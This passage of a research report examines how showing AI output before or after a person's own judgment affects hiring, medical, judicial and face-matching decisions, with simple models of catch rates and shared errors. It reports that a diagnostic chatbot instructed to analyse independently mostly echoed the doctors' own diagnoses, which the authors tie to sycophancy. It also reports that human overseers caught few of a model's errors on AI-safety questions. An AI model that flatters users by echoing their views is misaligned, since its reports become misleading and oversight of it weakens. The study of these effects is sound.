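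Comparing the two main experiments can't show whether time pressure makes people more likely to follow an AI, because the experiments also differed in other ways. In one, participants followed a biased AI and had four minutes to choose three people. Langer and colleagues set no time limit, but their ranking was accurate and their participants chose only one person. Langer and colleagues suggest that busy managers would be more tempted to follow a ranking without checking it.

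Experience could weaken or strengthen the shortlist's influence. People who know more about a subject anchor less on numbers, and a recruiter who uses a tool every day can learn where it fails. But daily use can also make checking seem unnecessary, particularly when the recruiter never finds out how the people she passed over would have performed. Hiring experience made no detectable difference in the Washington experiment, although few participants had much of it.

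For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals between September and December 2025. Most said they were in control of their hiring decisions, but many rarely checked what the AI gave them. One used an AI agent that approved 15% of applicants, and she said she could "almost blindly" move them to the next interview. She still felt in control because she remained responsible and the agent followed her instructions.

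The interviews show that this happens, but not how common it is. The researchers looked for people who already used generative AI in hiring, and only 19 of the 560 they contacted through LinkedIn took part.

Experience had also made some of these recruiters suspicious of candidates who matched a job too well, which they took as a sign that the applicant had asked an AI to rewrite their CV around the job advertisement. Privacy International found that both products gave higher scores to CVs ChatGPT had written from the advertisement than to CVs people had written themselves, even though the ChatGPT versions left out the names of employers and universities. Talenteria explained that a CV tailored this way contains more matching terms, so it may appear to fit better.

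A high score could therefore count against a candidate. If a recruiter thinks that a 9.5 probably means an AI-written CV, seeing the score first may lower her opinion of him. This would look like a contrast effect in the data, but the cause would be her inference about how he got the score. That inference could be unfair to someone who does match the job.

### A biased group without a wrong choice

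In an anchoring experiment, researchers can compare each estimate with the right answer. In recruiting, gender balance is a property of the whole group selected, so a recruiter can select an unbalanced group without making any choice that looks wrong on its own.

Suppose a recruiter contacts 20 people. Ten of the choices are clear, and half of those go to women. Each of the other ten is between an equally good man and woman, and she takes whoever comes first on the list. If the list puts the man first in seven of these pairs, she contacts 12 men and eight women. The order of the list has lowered the share of women from 50% to 40%, although everyone she contacted was at least as good as the alternative.

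Fabris and colleagues measured an effect of this kind for ethnicity. The candidate pools contained equal numbers of people with European and non-European backgrounds, and different participants saw them in different orders. When the list was ordered by suitability ratings, 54% of the people chosen were European. Moving European candidates up the list raised this share to about 58%, and moving non-European candidates up lowered it to 50%.

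The researchers emphasise that favouring non-European candidates produced only equality, while favouring Europeans produced a clear advantage. But compared with the suitability-based order, both changes moved the result by about the same amount. The outcomes differ mainly because the starting point already favoured Europeans.

Part of that starting advantage came from the wording of the profiles. Fabris and colleagues gave recent migrants foreign employers and universities, and less common job terms, such as "line operator" instead of "factory operative". Participants chose 12% of these candidates, compared with 18% of non-European candidates with local careers and 17% of Europeans. The researchers had designed the profiles to be equally suitable, but people who had rated them without seeing the names of people or organisations also gave the recent migrants lower scores. A ranking based on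 such ratings places recent migrants lower, and participants then penalise them again for their position.

A recruiter chooses a group one person at a time, so she can also use later choices to correct an imbalance in earlier ones. Anchoring experiments have no equivalent, since a participant who has overestimated the height of Mount Everest has no reason to underestimate the population of Chicago. But only one of the 12 recruiters whom Fabris and colleagues interviewed said she would deliberately look for people from under-represented groups.

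### AI output that comes before the list

In an anchoring experiment, the anchor is separate from the question, but in recruiting an AI may supply both. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because their interviewees used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise what candidates had said. One interviewee said he used AI to find patterns among the people his company had interviewed and to turn those patterns into an ideal profile, a job description and an interview plan.

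The job description matters because software often ranks candidates by how well their CVs match it. When Privacy International tested Talenteria, the default criteria were broad categories such as work experience, skills and education, but Talenteria says the current version extracts more specific requirements from the job description. If an AI adds an unnecessary requirement to the description, the software can now mark candidates down for lacking it, and a recruiter who reads the same description may too. The recruiter's judgment would then seem to confirm the ranking, though both would be based on the same mistake.

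Small changes to the criteria can also alter the list. In Manatal, adding a language requirement updated the recommended candidates and their percentage scores. A recruiter who adjusts the criteria until familiar names rise to the top may take the final list as independent support for her opinion, even though her opinion partly shaped the list.

AI-written questions raise a similar difficulty. For a technologist's job, Talenteria's question generator suggested asking about automation tools such as Terraform, Puppet, Chef and Ansible. A recruiter who uses that question will judge candidates partly on their knowledge of those tools. Scoring the answers before she sees the AI's score protects her from being influenced by that score, but the AI's question has already influenced which skills she assesses.

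AI summaries can limit the evidence a hiring manager sees. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that he puts AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager, and that people very rarely go back to the transcripts. A manager who reads only the summary can form her own opinion before seeing any AI score, but she can't consider answers the AI left out.

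## Does it help to make the reviewer judge first?

The hiring experiment by Langer, König and Busch compared both orders, but with a ranking that was never wrong. Researchers in medicine, criminal justice, education and face recognition have made the same comparison with AI that makes mistakes. In most of their experiments, people who judged first were less likely to follow the AI. They therefore made fewer mistakes when the AI was wrong, though sometimes this benefit disappeared once they saw its answer. In one experiment, judging first made people worse at catching the AI's errors.

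### The early experiments

In one of the first comparisons, published in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely a defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, report that participants were most accurate when they gave one estimate before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards, doing better than those who saw the algorithm's estimate first and those who never saw it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, describe the gain as marginal.

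In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who had answered first did better than those who saw the suggestion first, but still sometimes followed it. It is unclear how much of this benefit came from recording an answer, because Buçinca and colleagues combined their results for several ways of delaying the AI's advice, as Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*.

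Both of those experiments used members of the public, but Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists who worked for Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise their own. The AI agreed with the majority verdict of 10 to 13 other radiologists on 94% of the findings.

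The AI-first radiologists agreed with the AI on 91% of findings and the human-first radiologists on 89%. The gap is small partly because only 7% of the findings were present, so any two careful people would agree most of the time. The gap was wider when the AI flagged a finding as present. AI-first radiologists reported those findings 71% of the time and human-first radiologists 65%.

The AI flagged a finding whenever its confidence reached 60%, which allows a more precise test, because findings just above that threshold should differ little from those just below it. AI-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 percentage points. Human-first radiologists reported 25% and 40%, a jump of 15 points. Both groups judged the same X-rays, so the larger jump in the AI-first group comes from the flag influencing them more.

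The extra influence almost disappeared for findings that need immediate treatment. When the AI flagged one of these, AI-first radiologists reported it 67% of the time and human-first radiologists 65%. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing the data, but it suggests that professionals check more carefully when a mistake could be fatal.

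Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which is about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI. Nearly all of the revisions were towards the AI. Their final answers were therefore almost the same as if they had worked alone, and they got very little help from the AI even though it was more accurate than they were.

### Experiments with deliberately bad advice

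Real AI errors are often rare, so some researchers write the errors themselves. The clearest test of this kind is Yan's (2026) *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to work human-first, AI-first or without AI. The main analysis covers 218 of them. Each trainee read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each one, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched an expert panel's.

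Half the AI recommendations matched the panel's answer and half contained a deliberate mistake. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished her work. The bad recommendation was to call on students at random, based on the conclusion that she was disengaged.

When the recommendation was bad, human-first teachers answered correctly 54% of the time and AI-first teachers 37%. The human-first group copied the whole bad recommendation in 26% of cases, compared with 47% for the AI-first group. When the recommendation was good, the two groups scored almost the same, at 65% and 66%. Yan warns against concluding that judging first does no harm when the advice is good, because the confidence interval allows for a loss of roughly 12 points.

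Agudo and colleagues got a less encouraging result with simulated court decisions. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. An invented AI gave the right verdict in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third.

On the third case, where the AI's verdict was wrong, 66% of the human-first group gave the correct rating before seeing the verdict. In the AI-first group, only 37% did so when they gave their own rating after the verdict had left the screen. When the human-first group then saw the verdict and could confirm or change it, their accuracy fell to 43%, which was not significantly better than the AI-first group's 34% at the same step.

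Of the 74 people in the human-first group, only ten ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong verdict, and 32 gave the correct rating. The other 32 must have chosen "medium", the only rating left. All the witness statements pointed the same way, so many of these people were probably compromising between the evidence and the AI's verdict. A researcher who counted only full agreement with the AI would have missed 32 of the 42 wrong ratings.

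The second experiment used 260 people, nine cases and clearer witness statements, and the AI was wrong in three of the nine. Participants rated guilt from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI's verdict was guilty, the average rating was 18 among people who had not yet seen the verdict and 28 among those who had. When the statements pointed to guilt but the verdict was innocent, the averages were 80 and 71. But judging first made little difference to people's final answers. Once the human-first group had also seen the AI's verdicts, only 31% of them were right about all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 30% of the AI-first group.

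The final step may explain why Yan's teachers kept their advantage and the mock judges lost it. The teachers entered a new final answer and had no compromise option. The mock judges finished by confirming or changing the AI's verdict, which made that verdict the default. An organisation that asks for an independent judgement and then shows a "confirm" button may lose most of the benefit.

### An AI that appears only when it disagrees

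Kokje and colleagues asked people whether two photographs showed the same man, as a border guard does with a passport. The AI's answer was correct for 92.5% of the pairs. In the main experiment, 86 people each judged 40 pairs without AI and 40 with the AI's answer on screen from the start. For another 40 pairs, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs.

Overall accuracy was about 92% when people saw the AI's answer from the start and 93% when they judged first, a difference that was not significant. Contrary to the usual pattern, judging first helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The published error rates imply that people caught about 72% of the AI's errors when they saw its answer from the start, but only 62% when they judged first.

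Kokje and colleagues attribute this to shared errors. If a person and the AI make the same mistake, no disagreement appears and nobody looks again. Shared errors do occur, but they can't explain the gap. On the pairs that the AI got wrong, people's own first answers were wrong 26% of the time, compared with 28% for the final answers of people who saw the AI's answer from the start. The additional errors came from people who had first answered correctly but switched to the AI's wrong answer when they learned it was different, which happened in another 12% of these pairs.

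A warning that appears only on disagreement may be more persuasive than an answer that is always there, because it suggests that something has gone wrong. The face-matchers changed their answers in 44% of disagreements, while the radiologists did so in 5%. The radiologists had to look back through 33 findings to see where they differed from the AI, whereas the face-matchers answered one question and were immediately prompted to reconsider it. Each face-matcher saw only three pairs per condition on which the AI was wrong, so the exact catch rates are uncertain.

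In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues let 80 people decide when to see the AI's answer. The participants asked for it on 27% of the pairs and tended to follow it. Compared with when the answer was always visible, they did slightly worse when the AI was right and slightly better when it was wrong, though the latter difference was not significant. People seem to ask for advice when they are unsure, which is also when they are least able to recognise a mistake.

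### When the AI anchors on the doctor

In the trial with 70 doctors, the AI was a chatbot they could discuss each case with. Everett and colleagues gave each doctor an hour to diagnose up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the answers. The AI-first doctors averaged 85% and the human-first doctors 82%, both well above the 75% the human-first doctors averaged on their initial answers, before using the AI. The AI alone scored 87%.

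The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a 10-point gap. AI-first doctors did score significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most directly affect what happens to a patient. They scored 8.9% higher on these parts, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 16%. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so the result could be due to chance.

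Another possible explanation is that the human-first doctors got less useful advice, because the chatbot received their answers along with the case. Everett and colleagues tested whether its analysis was still independent, as its instructions required. In 48% of the sampled cases, the AI's list included all three diagnoses that the doctor had initially proposed. Lists that the AI wrote for the same cases without any doctor's answer included all three in only 3%.

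The pattern was similar but weaker for the recommended next steps, which overlapped completely 52% and 24% of the time. The researchers chose this analysis after reading the transcripts, and it covers only 58 conversations about two of the six cases. Even so, the difference between 14 of 29 lists and one of 29 is too large to attribute to chance.

A chatbot's reply depends on everything in its input, and telling it to ignore the doctor's answer doesn't remove that answer from the input. Everett and colleagues connect the result to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Training on human ratings can strengthen this tendency, because people often rate agreement highly.

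The effect on a doctor could be serious. If three of the AI's five possible diagnoses were hers, at most two could be new, and her own ideas would come back looking like a second opinion. Research on advice suggests that people can also anchor a human adviser by mentioning their own view, but a doctor may not expect this from an AI instructed to be independent.

The trial therefore changed two things at once, because the human-first doctors answered before seeing the AI's output and their answers influenced that output. A cleaner comparison would give the AI only the case in both groups. A few human-first doctors apparently did this by accident when they forgot to paste in their answers, which the researchers counted as a failure to follow instructions.

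### Results when the AI is right and when it is wrong

The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the experiments that report AI successes and errors separately. The two columns for a wrong AI show the catch rate. The radiologists' figures cover only findings on which experts usually agree. The mock judges' figures cover the step in the first experiment where they confirmed or changed the AI's verdict. The face-matching figures come from the published shares of each kind of error.

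| | AI right, human-first | AI right, AI-first | AI wrong, human-first | AI wrong, AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterinary radiologists | 94 | 96 | 66 | 62 |
| Trainee teachers | 65 | 66 | 54 | 37 |
| Mock judges | not reported | not reported | 43 | 34 |
| Face-matchers | 96 | 94 | 62 | 72 |

Judging first raised the catch rate in three of the four experiments, but only the increase for trainee teachers is clearly more than noise. The radiologists' four-point difference is about as large as its margin of error. The AI was also wrong most often in the teachers' experiment, where half of its recommendations were bad. Yan designed the mistakes to sound plausible but conflict with evidence in the scenario.

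Everett and colleagues did not report their results in this way, so we can't tell from their trial which order is better for catching the AI's errors. Because the AI scored 87%, the average mostly reflects its successes. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first could have accepted more of its mistakes and still scored higher on average.

The effect of order may also depend on whether the AI's judgement is positive or negative. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on product reviews, AI summaries swayed people more when they came before the customers' reviews. The published estimates imply that this difference came mostly from negative summaries. A negative summary moved people's attitude by about 1.5 points on the five-point scale when it came first and 0.6 when it came second. A positive summary moved it by only about 0.3 and 0.15, respectively. People had already read the seller's description,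 so they may have had little room to become more positive. If the pattern applies to other kinds of review, showing the AI's output first could do more harm when the AI rejects a candidate than when it recommends one.

People were also poor judges of this influence. The AI summary swayed them more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 16%. If an organisation asks its reviewers how much the AI influences them, they will probably underestimate it.

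### Better discrimination or less reliance on everything?

A reviewer who trusts the AI less will catch more of its errors, but she will also reject more of its correct answers. Her catch rate can rise even if she is no better at telling good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues separate the two effects by comparing her score with three others:

- *R* is the score of an ideally rational person who sees the case, the reviewer's own answer and the AI's, and decides which answer to follow.
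- *R*₀ is the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better on average.
- *R*ₘ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the reviewer does.

If *B* is the reviewer's actual score, her two losses are

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀).

Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. In 50 routine cases, the AI is right 90% of the time, and in 50 unusual ones it is right 30% of the time. An ideal reviewer follows the AI in the routine cases and keeps her own answer in the unusual ones, which gets 45 + 35 = 80 right. Always following the AI gets 60 right. A reviewer who follows the AI in 40 random cases, 20 of each kind, gets 48 right. One who follows it in 40 routine cases and no unusual ones gets 72 right.

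Her reliance loss is (80 − 72) / 20 = 0.4 and her discrimination loss is (72 − 48) / 20 = 1.2, so most of her loss comes from not knowing which cases are routine. If she followed the AI in exactly 50 cases, the ideal number, but still picked them at random, her reliance loss would fall to zero, but she would get only 50 cases right, two more than before.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two orders. The reanalysis found that people who judged first had a lower reliance loss, meaning they came closer to following the AI as often as they should. Their discrimination loss was slightly higher, so they were no better at choosing when to follow it.

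This result is less firm than it looks, because the method requires the answer each person gives before seeing the AI's, and people who see the AI's answer first don't give one. Any figure for that group therefore depends on an estimate of what they would have answered alone.

Other research confirms that the hard part is telling good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and judgements of fake videos. When people's initial answer differed from the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference, but not much. The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements and people ended up right in only about 52%, so they would have done better by always adopting the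 AI's answer.

The face-matchers were much better at telling when to switch to the AI's answer. Kokje and colleagues' figures imply that participants who disagreed with the AI switched about 59% of the time when it was right and 16% when it was wrong. They still caught fewer of the AI's errors than people who saw its answer from the start. People who are good at telling when to switch can still miss many errors if a design leads them to switch often.

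Changing the format of the advice may not help people tell correct advice from wrong advice either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. For every 10 percentage points more of the correct advice that people accepted, they rejected about nine points less of the wrong advice. This is very close to what would happen if they had agreed with the AI more often regardless of the case. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* reported a similar result for treatment plans.

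People in that 2026 study moved towards the plans the AI mentioned about as much when its advice was poor as when it was good.

Yan's experiment is the best evidence that judging first can help reviewers tell good AI advice from bad. The published comparisons imply that teachers without AI answered about 51% of the scenarios correctly. AI-first teachers gained about 15 points from good recommendations and lost about 14 from bad ones. Human-first teachers also gained about 14 points from good recommendations, but bad ones didn't lower their accuracy. If judging first had simply made them rely less on all advice, they should have gained less from the good recommendations too.

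Part of this may be luck, because the human-first group seems to have been slightly better at the task from the start. Judging first also didn't make teachers doubt their mistakes more. When they were wrong after a bad recommendation, their confidence averaged 63% in the human-first group and 65% in the AI-first group.

The kind of error probably matters as well. In Yan's scenarios, the text contained the evidence against each bad recommendation, so a teacher who had already worked through it could check the recommendation against what she had read. A defendant's file contains much less evidence about whether he will be arrested again, and thinking about the case first can't add more. Judging first seems most likely to help reviewers tell good recommendations from bad ones when a careful reader could find the AI's mistake in the material she already has.

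Keeping the human judgement completely independent doesn't solve this problem. Berger and colleagues also tested a rule under which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. This rule was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 4.5 points on average. But when the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than giving advice. The cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The rule also needs a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

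### The case for showing the AI's answer first

AI-first review may be faster. In Everett and colleagues' study, the AI-first doctors took 631 seconds per case and the human-first doctors took 688, but the difference was not significant. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the human-first average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became significant, but they had not planned that comparison. The radiologists took about 190 seconds per X-ray in either order. Saving about a minute on a ten-minute case would matter in a busy clinic, but the evidence for it is weak.

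AI also reduced the number of very poor answers in the doctors' trial, whether its answer came before or after the doctor's own. This supports using AI but doesn't favor showing its answer first. Still, a hospital may reasonably prefer AI-first review if it gives the same protection without an extra step.

The strongest argument against making the reviewer judge first applies when the AI is better than the person, because people who have committed themselves to an answer often refuse good advice. When the radiologists assessed findings that are dangerous to treat if they aren't really there, the AI raised false alarms 4% of the time, compared with 7% for radiologists who saw the AI's answer first and 9% for those who judged first. Radiologists who saw the AI's answer first were also more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. A hospital may benefit more when a disagreement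 leads to a second look than when a confident radiologist settles it alone.

But neither the AI-first radiologists nor the AI-first doctors scored higher than the AI alone. If the average score is all that matters, these results support removing the reviewer as much as they support showing her the AI's answer first. AI-first review also hides cases where the AI makes the reviewer's judgment worse. Everett and colleagues found that after the human-first doctors consulted the AI, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The researchers couldn't count such changes for the AI-first doctors, who hadn't recorded their own judgments before seeing the AI's answer.

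## When is a reviewer's independence worth protecting?

Whether to make reviewers rely less on an AI depends on how accurate the reviewer and the AI are, how often they make the same mistakes, and how harmful each kind of mistake is. The value of independence is easiest to calculate when the reviewer picks a single item from an AI's list.

### Picking one item from a shortlist

*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models a shortlist mathematically. An algorithm ranks *n* items and shows its top *k* to a person, who picks one. The pair succeeds only if the person picks the best of all *n* items. If *k* = 1, the algorithm decides alone, and if *k* = *n*, the person does.

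Both of them rank the items imperfectly, in a way that follows the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings. It makes a ranking less likely the more pairs of items it puts in the wrong order:

probability of ranking π = e^(−φ *d*(π\*, π)) / *Z*.

Here π\* is the correct ranking, *d* counts the pairs that π and π\* order differently, φ measures accuracy, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

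Anchoring changes what the person's ranking varies around. If the algorithm's ranking is πᵃ, the distance in her formula becomes

(1 − *w*) *d*(π\*, π) + *w* *d*(πᵃ, π),

where *w* is the anchoring weight. At *w* = 0, she ranks the items independently. At *w* = 1, she treats the algorithm's order as the truth, but her own ranking still varies randomly around it.

Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, from best to worst, and each pair in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability.

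| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 8/21 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 4/21 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4/21 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 2/21 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2/21 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1/21 |

A comes first with probability 12/21, so a person or an AI with this accuracy finds the best candidate 57.1% of the time alone.

Now the AI shows its top two and the person picks one. The AI shows A and B with probability 12/21, and A and C with probability 6/21. An independent person prefers A to B with probability 14/21 and A to C with probability 16/21. Together they find A with probability

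(12/21)(14/21) + (6/21)(16/21) ≈ 59.9%.

If she is fully anchored, she prefers the AI's first choice to its second with probability 14/21, or two thirds, whoever they are. The pair then finds A with probability

(12/21)(2/3) + (6/21)(1/3) ≈ 47.6%.

Anchoring mainly reduces how often the reviewer corrects the AI. In 20.0% of all cases, the AI ranks A second and an independent reviewer picks A anyway. In 17.2%, the AI ranks A first and she rejects A. For a fully anchored reviewer, these figures are 9.5% and 19.0%. She still departs from the AI's order, but no longer because of anything she knows about the candidates. She would do better to copy the AI's first choice every time, which would mean picking A in 57.1% of cases.

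Even weak anchoring can cancel the benefit. In this example, an anchoring weight of a quarter lowers the pair's success rate to 57.0%, about what either member would achieve alone, and a weight of a half lowers it to 53.8%. When Donahue and colleagues simulated lists drawn from five items, the pair beat both members only when anchoring was fairly weak or the list was short.

They also proved two general results for the Mallows model. If the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and independent, the pair always does better with a list of two than either does alone. If the person is fully anchored, the pair does worse than the algorithm alone, however long the list and however accurate she is.

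The person's accuracy matters more than the AI's because she makes the final choice. Suppose one of them is more accurate, and each pair of candidates in the wrong order cuts the probability of that one's ranking to a third. Working alone, the more accurate one picks the best candidate, A, 69.2% of the time. If that is the person, the two together pick A 67.6% of the time. If it is the AI, they pick A only 63.7% of the time, even though nobody is anchored. A very good AI almost always shortlists A, but the person can still pick someone else.

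An AI with different weaknesses can help more than one that ranks the items correctly. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who is choosing between three routes. She mistakes the second-best route for the best 10% of the time but never prefers the worst. If a map shows her only the best and worst routes, she always chooses correctly, because the route she might mistake for the best is missing. A map that agreed with her true preferences would show her the best two and leave her error rate at 10%.

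The shortlist model's main limitation is that the person can't search beyond the list. When the AI omits A, which happens one time in seven in the example, she can't choose him. A Jobindex recruiter can search further, but doing so doesn't necessarily improve the choice. If the person gives the omitted candidate the same consideration as the other two, she is choosing alone again. Her success rate falls from 59.9% to 57.1% because she ignores the useful information that the AI left that candidate out.

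The model also assigns no value to a good second choice, even though recruiters contact many people. It weights all failures equally, which is a serious limitation when the person's job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

### A higher score with fewer errors caught

This report illustrates the question with its own model of review, in which a person and an AI answer the same yes-or-no questions. The AI is right with probability *p*. The person, working alone, would be right with probability *h*, independently of whether the AI is right. When her own answer would differ from the AI's, she adopts the AI's with probability *r*. Protecting her independence means lowering *r*.

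Her final answer is right if both were right, if only the AI was right and she adopts its answer, or if only she was right and she keeps hers:

accuracy = *ph* + *p*(1 − *h*)*r* + (1 − *p*)*h*(1 − *r*).

This simplifies to *h* + (*p* − *h*)*r*, so accuracy rises with *r* exactly when the AI is better than the person. To correct an AI error, however, she must be right and keep her answer:

catch rate = *h*(1 − *r*).

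The catch rate always falls as *r* rises, however good the AI is.

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 80%. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases, 100 of which the AI gets wrong.

| | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught | 56 | 16 |
| AI errors missed | 44 | 84 |
| Correct AI answers overridden | 126 | 36 |
| Final answers right | 830 | 880 |

Following the AI more often raises accuracy from 83% to 88% but cuts the catch rate from 56% to 16%. An organisation that measured only accuracy would conclude that its reviewers had improved. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that a design change can raise accuracy just by making people accept more of the AI's answers, without making them better at spotting the wrong ones.

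With *r* = 0.3, the reviewer misses 40 fewer AI errors but overrides 90 more correct answers. The column with the lower *r* is therefore better if missing an AI error does more than 90/40 = 2.25 times as much harm as overriding a correct answer.

To get the general rule, let *M* be the cost of a missed AI error and *W* the cost of a wrong override. Raising *r* by a small amount adds *M*(1 − *p*)*h* per unit to the expected cost and saves *Wp*(1 − *h*). The lower *r* is better when

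*M* / *W* > *p*(1 − *h*) / ((1 − *p*)*h*).

The right-hand side is the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. In the example, these are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, which gives 2.25 again. If the AI is right 99% of the time, its odds are 99 to 1 and the break-even ratio is about 25. So as an AI improves, protecting the reviewer's independence makes sense only for increasingly serious errors. Clearing a dangerous payment may easily be more than 25 times as bad as briefly delaying a harmless one. In hiring, a missed error and a wrong override can each mean losing a good candidate, so the ratio may not reach even 2.25.

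In this model, both losses change linearly with *r*, so the best value of *r* is always 0 or 1, and the reviewer should either ignore the AI or always follow it. Both 83% and 88% are also below the 90% that the AI achieves alone. To do better than both her own judgment and the AI's, a reviewer has to be able to tell which answer is right, because choosing between them at random can't beat the better of the two.

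### When both make the same mistake

People and AI systems often find the same cases hard. Let *h*₀ be the person's accuracy on cases the AI gets wrong and *h*₁ her accuracy on the rest. The catch rate becomes *h*₀(1 − *r*), and the break-even cost ratio becomes

*p*(1 − *h*₁) / ((1 − *p*)*h*₀).

Suppose the reviewer is still right 80% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time when the AI is wrong. With *r* = 0.3, her catch rate drops from 56% to 35%, and the break-even ratio rises from 2.25 to 3. Joint accuracy stays at 83%, because it depends only on *p*, her overall accuracy and *r*. An organisation could therefore know how accurate the AI, the reviewer and their joint decisions are, and still greatly overestimate how many AI errors she catches.

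*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between human and AI errors on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether a planned action is unsafe. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time overall, but only 36.7% when Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong. Even if the three people never deferred to Sonnet, their combined answer would have missed almost two thirds of its errors.

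Still, people were a more independent check than a second AI. Their errors correlated with the models' at 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the committee would have been right 78.0% of the time, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But Shi and colleagues tried many automatic rules for choosing between the two answers, and on average these did no better than always using the more accurate source.

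They also tested a shortlist in which the AI proposed up to three answers in random order, with a short reason for each and its preferred answer unmarked. Committees with the list were right on 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, down from 36.7%. On the questions Sonnet got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% compared with 62.5%, even though the committees were much less able to correct the AI. The researchers caution that this comparison doesn't prove the list caused the difference.

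When the AI's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, raters picking from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in a set of questions about AI deception and 16% of the time in a set about values. In the example with three candidates, an independent person picks A about 70% of the time when the AI ranks A second, and a fully anchored person picks A 33% of the time. But the raters never saw the AI's ranking, so it couldn't have anchored them. The reasons that misled the AI probably misled them too, so hiding the ranking only partly protects independence.

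Shared errors also reduce the benefit of combining numerical estimates. If the errors of two equally accurate estimates have correlation ρ, averaging the estimates multiplies the expected squared error by (1 + ρ)/2. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared forecasts by people and by GPT-5. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 for questions about future events and 0.22 for the results of social science experiments. At those correlations, averaging would leave 98% and 61% of the expected squared error, compared with 50% for independent estimates.

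Changing the AI can sometimes make it a more useful second opinion. When Byun and Wilder told the model to reason as a contrarian, the correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.50 for future events and from 0.22 to −0.34 for experiments. None of their other attempts produced a negative correlation, and even with this one, the combined forecasts were only slightly more accurate than the best forecast based on people's answers alone.

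### What agreement is worth

A reviewer's agreement with the AI is also stronger evidence that an answer is right when their errors are independent. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time (*p* = 0.9) and the reviewer 80% (*h* = 0.8). If their errors are independent and they record their answers separately, the answers they agree on are right 97.3% of the time. If the reviewer has the same overall accuracy but is right on only half of the AI's errors, this falls to 93.8%, so an agreed answer is more than twice as likely to be wrong.

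Now suppose that errors are independent again, but the organisation sees only her final answer, and she has switched to the AI's answer in 80% of the cases where they disagreed. When her final answer matches the AI's, it is right 91.1% of the time. The AI alone is right 90% of the time, so her approval adds almost no assurance.

People may not allow for overlap between their own information and the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses this mistake. Someone who treats the two sources as independent counts the shared information twice and gives the AI's answer too much weight.

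An experiment on used-car prices found a similar mistake. The AI combined an assessment of a car's photographs with an assessment of its specifications, and some of the 240 participants could see both. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that people followed the AI more when they could see that the two assessments agreed. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

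### Reviewers who can tell good advice from bad

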